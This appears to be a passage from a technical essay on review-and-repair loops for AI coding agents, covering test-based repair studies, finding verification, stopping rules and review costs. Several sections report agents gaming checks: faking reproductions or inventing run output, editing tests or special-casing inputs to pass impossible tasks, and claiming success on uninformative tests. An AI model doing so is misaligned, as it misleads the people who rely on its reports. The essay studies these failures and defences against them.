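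A failing test can confirm a finding and a proof can dismiss one, while a passing test or a failed proof leaves the question open. Two recent systems combine formal methods with tests for this reason. *FM-Agent* (2026) has a model reason about code in the style of a formal proof, and *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) analyses a program with symbols in place of specific inputs. Both count a bug as confirmed only after an actual run triggers it.

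### Repair against a failing test

The most direct measurement of repair against real tests is *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026). It gave seven models 164 problems from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, both sets of short Python exercises. The models were four versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. When a program failed the benchmark's tests, the model received the task, its own code and the error message, and tried again, with up to four repairs allowed. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over the seven models.

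| After | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| One repair | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Two repairs | 88.7% | 85.0% |
| Three repairs | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Four repairs | 90.4% | 87.5% |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. The first two repairs produced 76 to 95 percent of the total gain.

In the simple model of repair and damage, nearly all programs end up correct if the damage rate is zero and the repair rate stays constant. But the repair rate fell here. On HumanEval, the first repair fixed 34 percent of the failing programs, the second 14 percent of those still failing, the third 12 percent and the fourth under 4 percent. There were a few problems that none of the seven models solved.

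The loop stopped as soon as the tests passed, so no solved problem could become unsolved. This is an advantage over a loop that keeps editing until a reviewer has no more comments, but it doesn't show that the models edit carefully. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick's successive programs gave a wrong answer, failed on an undefined name, gave two more wrong answers, and finally ran out of time. The same tests were used to guide the repairs and to score them, so a program that was right only on the tested inputs counted as solved.

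On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77 percent of programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only 45 percent of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name nearly gives the fix, while a wrong answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in the logic. Most serious findings in a code review concern code that runs but behaves incorrectly.

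### Does the test output help, or only the verdict?

A failing test shows that the code needs more revision, and its output gives the fixer information about the fault. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated these effects on 378 MBPP tasks, using three small Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight retries per task. The table shows the share of tasks solved, depending on what the model saw after a failure.

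| What the model saw | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The program, the output and a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Test output was never significantly better than a bare notice that the program had failed. The two smaller models did best when they started again without seeing their failed program. Models that saw it returned a nearly identical program in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started afresh. For these models, the test was useful mainly for deciding which attempt to accept.

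Stronger models seem to benefit more from seeing the error message. In Arimbur's study, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3 percent of HumanEval problems by repair and 90.9 percent with five independent attempts, which used twice as many tokens (the pieces of text by which providers measure usage). The smallest Llama model did better with independent attempts. The independent attempts also used more randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error message. Teams now use much stronger models than these, so I expect test output to help their fixers, but neither study shows how much.

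### Tests that agents choose for themselves

In both experiments the tests came with the task. On real projects, agents often decide for themselves what to run, and testing then helps much less. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex repair 200 real bugs from SWE-bench, with and without access to the projects' tests. Without access, the agents solved only 1.25 percentage points fewer tasks on average, not a significant difference, and Claude Code used less than half as many tokens.

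The failures suggest that the agents' tests couldn't distinguish a good patch from a bad one, which would explain this result without implying that tests hardly matter. Among patches that Claude Code tested and that later failed the official evaluation, 81 percent had passed its own tests at least once. For Codex, all of them had.

In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded every check that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit in 643 runs on 110 tasks. They repeated each check on the original buggy code, the agent's version and the developers' own repair. A useful check fails on the buggy code and passes on both repairs. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46 percent carried no information about the bug. In their example, the bug produces wrong dates for some countries, and the agent's test checks that the output is text, which was already true before the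 repair. In 24 percent of runs without any intervention, the agent submitted a patch backed only by uninformative checks.

Xu and Wu also tried telling the agent when a check would have passed on the buggy code. This reduced the share of such badly supported submissions by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to consider the evidence. It made no detectable difference to how many bugs the agent repaired, and it had no extra benefit over the reminder with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra. A harness could still replay a fixer's tests on the code from before the fix, and reject its report that "all tests pass" if they pass there too.

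### Anthropic's filter on findings

A team can also require evidence for a finding before it reaches the fixer. In Anthropic's hosted reviewer, separate agents do this in a verification step, according to Heise's *Anthropic relieves developers*.

The verifying agents are also language models, so their check is only partly independent. It is stronger when they must cite concrete evidence. Anthropic suggests that teams require a file and line number for any claim about behaviour, "not an inference from naming". Each posted comment includes a section on how the reviewer verified the problem, which a fixer could use to recheck the claim.

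How much a filter helps depends on what goes into it. Let T be the share of candidate findings that are true, k the share of true findings the filter keeps, and m the share of false findings it lets through. Then

```
share of posted findings that are true = T·k / (T·k + (1−T)·m)
```

With invented values of T = 0.5, k = 0.9 and m = 0.1, the filter raises the share of true findings from 50 to 90 percent and loses a tenth of the real faults.

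When Anthropic launched its AI code reviewer in March 2026, it reported that the share of its pull requests getting substantive review comments had risen from 16 percent to 54 percent. Of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, 84 percent received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. The reviewer comments much more often than people had, but these figures don't measure whether its comments are right. The 16 percent baseline was also low, since Anthropic says that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and many pull requests got only a quick look.

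The evidence for accuracy is that engineers marked under 1 percent of findings as incorrect. If half the candidates were false and the filter kept 90 percent of the true ones, it could let through at most about 1 in 110 false findings to reach that error rate. The filter may be that good, or the search step may produce few false findings, but engineers may also have left false findings unmarked. In an unattended loop nobody marks findings, so the evidence has to come from the code.

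### No repair without a reproduction

A stricter rule is that the fixer may act on a finding only if the reviewer supplies a *reproduction*, a test or a series of commands that makes the fault happen. In outline:

```
test = reproduction(finding)
if test passes on the current code: return the finding to the reviewer
if test expects something nobody asked for: ask a person
revision = fixer(code, finding, test)
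accept revision only if this test and all earlier tests pass
```

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies the first part of this rule to bug reports. One agent checks the report's claims against the code and documentation. In one case, a report claimed that a memory operation in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, was unsafe. The agent rejected the report because newer documentation for the Rust language had changed the relevant rule. If a report passes this check, a second agent writes and runs a reproduction of the bug, and a third runs it again independently.

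The third agent is there because models sometimes fake reproductions. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary agents are biased towards success, and sometimes produce a script that doesn't trigger the bug or invent the output of a run. AnyPoC produced 37 percent more valid reproductions of real bugs than agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports.

The system also checked more than 2,000 unverified reports on 12 large projects, including Firefox and Chromium. It found 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108 and fixed 92. The projects adopted 46 of the reproductions as permanent tests, which can catch the same bugs if later revisions reintroduce them. The new bugs make up at most about 6 percent of the reports. Some of the other reports may also have described real bugs, because the system can fail to reproduce a real bug.

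A reviewer that is allowed to run code must also be required to run the submitted program unchanged. In an extra experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed 300 short programs. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, which does not show whether the original was broken. It ran the submitted program unchanged only once. Codex caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 that passed their tests.

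A test can also fail because it expects the wrong behaviour. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests meant to fail if a proposed change contained a bug. They reported 41 failures to engineers, and only 8 were real bugs, though 4 of those would have caused serious failures. Tests often fail because the change was meant to alter the behaviour they check. If a team shortens the logout limit to 20 minutes, a test that expects users to stay logged in for 29 and a half will fail on correct code. *ReProAgent* (2026) deals with this by comparing each failing test and its output with the original bug report before accepting the test.

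The rule would reduce the rounds spent on false findings, but we don't know by how much, because none of these studies ran a full review loop with and without it. It would also hold back true findings that are hard to reproduce. In the login example from Anthropic's manual, the fault appears only when a session renewal collides with a logout, and a test might trigger it once in a thousand runs. Such a finding should go to a person, along with the reason the reviewer couldn't reproduce it.

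### Changing the test instead of the code

When a passing test ends the loop, the fixer can pass by changing the test or by writing code that recognises the tested inputs. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often passed the tests in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of programming tasks altered so that no legitimate solution could pass. A fixer in a review loop can face the same situation if a false finding comes with a test that contradicts the requirements.

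A less obvious problem is code that passes the tests the agent can see but does little else correctly. *SpecBench* gives agents visible tests of individual features, then runs hidden tests that use several features together. The agents almost always passed the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew as the tasks became more complex.

A team can protect against direct tampering by storing the tests where the fixer can't edit them and running them on a clean copy of the project. Hidden tests help against code that fits only the visible ones, but only if the fixer doesn't see their output, since a few rounds of feedback would reveal what they check. Locking every test isn't practical, because a legitimate change sometimes makes an old test wrong. When that happens, the fixer should have to propose the test edit separately and say which requirement changed.

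### Findings that tests can't settle

Even sound tests cover only part of what a program should do. The replication of Jin and Chen's study shows how much this can distort estimates of a reviewer's accuracy. It started with 424 programs labelled correct, nearly all of which had passed the strongest tests available. Further checks found that 79 failed on valid inputs. In one batch of 39 newly discovered defects, reviewers had already named 29 when they rejected the programs. When reviewers had to explain and fix the fault, their false rejection rate was 16 percent under the original labels and 5.9 percent under the corrected ones.

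The corrected rate may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected. But many supposedly false findings were true, and a harness that overruled the reviewer whenever the tests passed would have discarded them. It makes sense to reject a revision that breaks a passing test suite, but passing tests are weak evidence against a finding about behaviour they don't cover.

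Some findings, such as that a name is confusing or a design will be hard to extend, have no test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers also have to infer unstated requirements and judge how parts of a program interact where no executable check applies. It recommends starting with the claims that would matter most if they were wrong and asking what could disprove each one.

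That approach can work for more findings than one might expect. A complaint that a page is slow becomes testable once the team sets a time limit. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) converted selected comments by human reviewers into tests, then used them to judge whether an AI reviewer's comments led a coding agent to the same improvement. But someone still has to decide what the code should do. In Contrast Security's run with the unprotected delete function, a reviewer could have sent a request without logging in and shown that the record disappeared. The product reviewer could have accepted that result and still objected to the login check, because the specification didn't ask for one.

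## Rules for ending the loop

Tests leave some findings unresolved, so a loop also needs a rule for when to stop. The invented log below records five reviews of an agent's change to how a website handles login sessions. After each review, the fixer works on every finding.

| Review | Blocking findings | New nits | What the blocking findings are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Renewing a session can collide with a logout; three others |
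| 2 | 2 | 2 | The same collision; expired sessions work for another minute |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | The collision's repair logs users out on their other devices |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Changing a password leaves old sessions open |

The password fault has been there since the first version. Four common rules treat this loop very differently:

| Rule | Where it stops | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
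| At most three rounds | After the revision that follows review 3 | The team gets a repair that nobody has reviewed |
| Stop when a review has no findings | Still running after review 5 | The fixer starts on the password fault |
| Call a person if blocking findings don't fall, or if one returns | Review 2 | A person sees the two open findings |
| Ignore new nits after the first review, and stop when nothing blocks | Review 4 | The loop reports success with the password fault still in the code |

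In reality the log would differ from rule to rule, because a fixer that ignores nits makes fewer edits.

### A fixed number of rounds

A round limit guarantees that the loop ends, so most other rules need one as a backstop. But the end of the loop doesn't show whether the code is finished or the loop only reached the limit. Contrast Security distinguishes "done" from "done trying" because its email run hit the limit with the bypass still open.

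A harness can avoid confusion about a loop's outcome by recording why it stopped. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) proposes five end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An exhausted budget never counts as success, so a harness that follows this scheme would not merge code just because the budget ran out. Macedo read fifty loops in a public catalogue of instructions for coding agents and found that 74 percent named their end states. The catalogue isn't a random sample, and 78 percent of its loops use a single agent, so the share could be quite different for loops that pair a writer with a reviewer.

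A limit can also leave the last edit unreviewed. This happens in MARS, a review system that *Adversarial Review* uses for comparison. In the version for repairing real projects, MARS stops after the second revision, and even when the reviewers accept the code, the author may reread it and fix another bug. Ending on a review is safer, since a revision can break working code. If that last review reports a blocking finding, the loop has run out of budget without succeeding.

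### Waiting for silence

*Adversarial Review* describes an unusually strict version of the rule that ends the loop at a clean review. A reviewer reads the code, and a critic then checks the review for false findings and missed bugs. If the two disagree, they exchange arguments, for at most five rounds in the experiments. The main agent edits the code only after this exchange. The loop ends when the reviewer finds nothing on its first pass and the critic agrees immediately.

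This can take a long time even if the code is already clean. Let a be the chance that the reviewer reports something anyway, and b the chance that the critic objects to a clean review. Both have to be satisfied in the same round, so the earlier formula 1/(1−f) becomes

```
average number of rounds = 1 / ((1−a)·(1−b))
```

With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the loop takes 7.1 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the reviewer alone. Some of these rounds follow disagreements the agents have already settled. If the critic refutes a false finding and the reviewer withdraws it, both now accept the code, but the rule still requires another round.

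With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the protocol solved 87 percent of 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The same model solved 77 percent both without review and with a single reviewer, and 82 percent with MARS, which combines the verdicts of three independent reviewers. On the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the protocol solved 75.2 percent, compared with 71.6 percent without review and 72.6 percent with MARS. It fixed 18 more bugs than the unreviewed agent but used about 4.5 times as many tokens, and chance could account for part of the difference.

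These results don't show whether the strict stop rule helped, because no test loosened the rule while keeping the reviewer and critic. The SWE-bench runs also allowed at most two rounds of edits to the plan and two to the code. With the invented rates above, 74 percent of loops on clean code would not satisfy the rule within two rounds.

The two agents can also agree for bad reasons. In a test on 100 real pull requests, one critic raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The protocol had an F1 of 0.457 on this test, the lowest of four methods. Revised prompts then required the critic to either cite code against a finding or ask for evidence, and required the reviewer to answer with code. This raised the F1 to 0.533, the highest of the four.

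One clean review may be luck. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, recommends waiting for two in a row. In the earlier invented example, where one silent review raised the chance that a program is correct from 67 to 74 percent, a second would raise it to 80 percent if the reviews were independent. If p is the chance that clean code gets a clean review, the average number of reviews until two clean ones in a row is

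```
(1+p) / p²
```

Suppose a reviewer has probability p of reporting nothing when the code is clean, and that each review is independent. If the loop ends only after two reviews in a row report nothing, clean code with p = 0.6 needs an average of 4.4 reviews, compared with 1.7 if one such review is enough. With p = 0.1, it needs 110 instead of 10. Requiring two in a row is therefore practical only with a reviewer that rarely reports anything in clean code.

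A harness should also check that the review finished. According to Anthropic's manual, the company's hosted reviewer skips reviews once the customer reaches a monthly spending cap. If a review fails or times out, its title indicates this, but it ends with the same neutral status as a completed review. A harness that checks only for the absence of findings could treat either case as approval.

### Calling a person

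Contrast Security uses two warning signs: a count of blocking findings that doesn't fall, and a finding that appears in two consecutive rounds. The two tests detect different problems. In the invented log, the returning collision triggers the second test at review 2, but the first doesn't trigger until review 5 because the count falls from four to two to one to zero.

That alarm might be too early, since one more revision would fix the collision. But that revision would also break logins on other devices, and a person might have chosen a simpler repair.

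The count test also gives many false alarms, because the share of remaining faults that a reviewer finds varies randomly. In the earlier example of 20 faults, each with a 30 percent chance of detection per round, the second count is at least as high as the first in about 34 percent of loops, even though every repair works. If all these faults were blocking, the rule would require a person to step in after two rounds in about a third of healthy loops. Requiring two rounds without progress, as Macedo does in an example loop that writes tests, can reduce the false alarms.

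A simple text comparison will miss some returning findings, because reviewers can describe the same fault in different words or attach it to different lines. A reproduction of the fault would make matching more reliable, since the harness can rerun it after each revision to check whether the fault has returned.

Neither test provides a way to finish successfully. Both can also miss a bad repair that makes findings disappear, such as deleting the feature. A loop therefore needs a separate condition for success. The person it calls in needs the fixer's replies as well as the list of open findings.

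### Raising the bar after the first review

A team can also make later reviews less demanding. Under the `REVIEW.md` rule that Anthropic suggests, reviews after the first leave out new nits and "post Important findings only". The first review can still mention a confusing name, but later reviews can't start another round over a new complaint about style.

A team can use the count of Important findings to block a merge, and can also end the loop when that count reaches zero, even if nits remain. Pre-existing bugs are counted separately, so a team that wants to fix them has to check that count too.

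A stopping rule based on severity depends on labels that are hard to assign consistently. In a follow-up to Calboreanu's study, a panel of four AI models relabelled 18 of the defects he had found. They agreed well with him on the type of defect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The kappa for severity was only 0.46, and with so few defects the true value could be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.8.

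The nit in Anthropic's sample output is a function that silently returns zero on malformed input. If that function totals a customer's bill, the bug could be serious, but the rule would hide it if the reviewer first noticed it in round two.

A team can reduce this risk by defining severity by its consequences. Anthropic's training material reserves the label Important for findings that would "break behavior, leak data or breach a policy". The reviewer could also save the suppressed nits in a list for a person to read later, without starting another round.

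### The same rules on a real log

Calboreanu's study is a useful test of these rules because it reports every round of a long audit. Claude agents checked 7,152 lines of written instructions, in eight files, for a system of seven AI agents, with fixes between rounds. The instructions were prompts rather than program code, but they specified the data the seven agents passed to one another. The Claude agents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects in the nine rounds.

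A three-round limit would have stopped the audit with 16 of the 51 defects still to come. An alarm that goes off when the defect count doesn't fall would have gone off in round three. Calboreanu rated five defects as high severity, and all five appeared in round four or later, so a loop that stopped when a round reported no high-severity defects would have ended after the first round.

One of those five turned up in round eight. One agent had instructions to write a field called `priority_score`, while the next had instructions to read `fix_priority`. Calboreanu thinks this mismatch could have produced empty results without an error message.

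But the audit had changed by then. In the first two rounds the agents read one file at a time, so they could not notice that two files disagreed. They only began reading all eight together in round six. They might have caught the mismatch much sooner if they had done so in round one, though this was not tested.

A smaller experiment suggests that a single full reading would often find most of the defects. Models from four companies each read a set of four short files in three separate runs, and every run found at least four of the five planted defects. Claude missed a mismatch between two files in one of its runs, so a single full reading isn't completely reliable.

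### When the drafts stop changing

Another approach ignores the findings and measures how much the text changes. Shrivastava does this with a loop in which a writer answers a question and a critic comments on the answer. A small model converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If e(t) is the embedding of draft t, the distance from the previous draft is

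```
d(t) = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1))
```

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so a distance near zero means the draft's meaning has barely changed. The loop stops when the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row. Requiring two small changes makes the loop less likely to stop by chance.

The proof that the loop terminates depends only on its round limit, so it would hold even if the distance measure were useless.

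Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. The writer, the critic and the judge of answer quality all used a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The writer produced six drafts for each question, and Shrivastava then applied every rule to those same drafts to see where it would have stopped the loop. The five baselines were stopping after one, three or six rounds, stopping when the critic approved, and stopping at a random point. The table leaves out the random baseline, which has no figures in the main results.

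| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | same | 0.670 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | same | 0.670 |
| Meaning stops changing | 3.9 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| Full rule, with a quality check | 2.4 | 129% more | 0.666 |

The distance rule saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a limit of three rounds saved more tokens and scored about the same. The critic's approval never ended a loop early. The first draft had the highest average score, although its lead over the sixth draft was not statistically significant.

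The full rule also stopped when the quality score failed to improve. It needed the fewest rounds of any rule that allowed revision, but it more than doubled the cost because the judge had to score each draft. A stop rule has to cost less than the rounds it saves. In a code review loop, a harness could avoid the cost of an extra judge by using the reviewer's existing findings to decide when to stop.

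I would not apply the HotpotQA scores to code, because those answers are short and the writer often gets them right the first time. Also, if a loop keeps switching between `l - k + 1` and `l - k`, every distance is small, so the distance rule would treat the cycle as finished code. A harness can detect exact cycles with less computation by comparing each version with all the earlier ones.

Combining the distance with another signal may help. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a loop to improve proposals for telescope time. The loop stopped after three rounds, or earlier if two successive drafts were more than 0.90 similar and the reviewer's score had changed by less than one point. Stopping early required both conditions because the writer sometimes answered serious criticism with superficial edits, and because a score can stay the same by chance.

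### Running on and choosing the best version

The last version isn't always the best, so a loop can run for a fixed time and then return to an earlier version. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, tested this at Massachusetts General Hospital. Their system repeatedly rewrote a prompt that told Llama 3.1 70B how to find a symptom in medical notes. They used 200 notes to guide the rewriting and another 200 to test the results. The table gives the F1 score on the test notes.

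| Symptom | Share of notes with it | First version | Seventh version | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The seventh version was worse than the first for all three symptoms. On brain fog, the system swung between finding every case and finding none, as each correction overcompensated for the last.

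Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent monitored the scores and told the system to try another direction when they stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced an F1 of 0.47 on the notes that guided the rewriting but zero on the test notes. In the second, a selector agent waited until all seven versions were ready and chose the one with the best score on the notes that had guided the rewriting. The paper recommends letting the system run and then picking the best outcome.

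The selector prevented the worst results, but it chose the first version every time. Stopping after one version would have given the same three prompts at about a seventh of the cost, though nobody could have known that in advance. The selector also missed the best prompt for brain fog, the second version. Only about six of the 200 notes in each set mentioned brain fog, so a single note could change the score a lot.

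When choosing among many versions, the one with the highest score may simply have been lucky. In Shrivastava's experiment, picking the best-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785. But the same noisy judge would have picked the draft and graded it, so part of that gain is probably luck. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), about prompts for labelling classroom dialogue, recommends choosing the version using data that did not guide the revisions.

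For code, the best available score usually comes from a set of tests. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a loop that writes code to reproduce published statistics and scores each attempt by how closely the results match. If the code isn't good enough, the next attempt starts with the best version so far and the latest one, along with their errors. The loop ends when the score reaches a threshold such as 95, or after a maximum number of attempts. It then returns the best version with a list of remaining discrepancies for people to check.

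A review loop could choose a version in a similar way by collecting the reproductions from every round and running all of them on every version. The number of findings would be a poor score, since a version may have few findings only because its review was careless. Even with good tests, returning to an earlier version can discard a valuable repair that no test covers. In the invented log, ordinary login tests might pass on every version, so they would not help the harness choose the one without the session collision.

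### What another round costs

Since March 2026, Anthropic has quoted an average price of 15 to 25 dollars a review, with large pull requests costing more. At that average, the fifty reviews of the Claude Code pull request would cost a customer 750 to 1,250 dollars, not counting the fixer's work. If a team has set the reviewer to run after every push, it pays for one review instead of four when the fixer pushes four repairs together.

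Macedo suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass verification. If a team spends 800 dollars on reviews and merges eight changes, each costs 100 dollars. The figure rises when a loop keeps spending money without producing accepted changes. But a reviewer that approved everything would score well on this measure, so a team also needs to count the bugs that people find after the merge.

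Whether another review is worth its price depends mainly on what a missed fault would cost. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the code still has one serious fault, which would cost 5,000 dollars after the merge, and that each review has a one in three chance of finding the fault if it exists. The next review then has a 3.3 percent chance of finding it, so that review is worth about 167 dollars. If it finds nothing, the fault is less likely to exist, and the following review is worth 115 dollars. If the reviews keep finding nothing, the sixth is worth 24 dollars and the seventh 16, which is less than a typical price of 20. If the fault would cost only 500 dollars, even the first review isn't worth paying for.

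All the inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that each review is an independent chance to find the fault. If the fault is of a kind the reviewer can't detect, further reviews won't help. The calculation also leaves out revisions, which can break working code. If the next revision is as likely to add a serious fault as to remove one, another round isn't worth running even if it's free.

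### The case for stopping early, and against it

The strongest reason to stop early is that later rounds often uncover fewer defects and can still damage the code. VirtusLab's *Agent fleet self-reviews* reports that, on the MCR-Bench benchmark, models detect fewer defects in later review rounds than in the first. Stopping early also saves time, since six reviews at Anthropic's average speed take two hours, during which other people may change the same code.

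The same page cites evidence for continuing the loop. In internal research at Cursor, code from agents that went through three to five cycles of errors and repairs had substantially fewer defects after the merge than code from agents that made one pass. VirtusLab attributes this to test results, which give the agent new information in every cycle. If that is right, the two findings don't conflict, since asking a reviewer to look again adds much less information than a failing test.

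Late reviews sometimes find serious problems. The field mismatch in Calboreanu's audit turned up in round eight, when the agents were reading all the files together. After paddo switched to a second model, it often found serious bugs in changes that Claude had already passed. Because the review had changed in both cases, neither is good evidence for another review by the same reviewer with the same view of the code.

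A team can therefore stop the ordinary loop fairly early and use some of the effort saved for a different kind of review. For the login change, the loop could stop after review 4, when nothing blocks the merge. Another model could then read the finished version once, along with all the session code, including the function that changes passwords. The fixer would start again only if that review reported a blocking fault and a test reproduced it.
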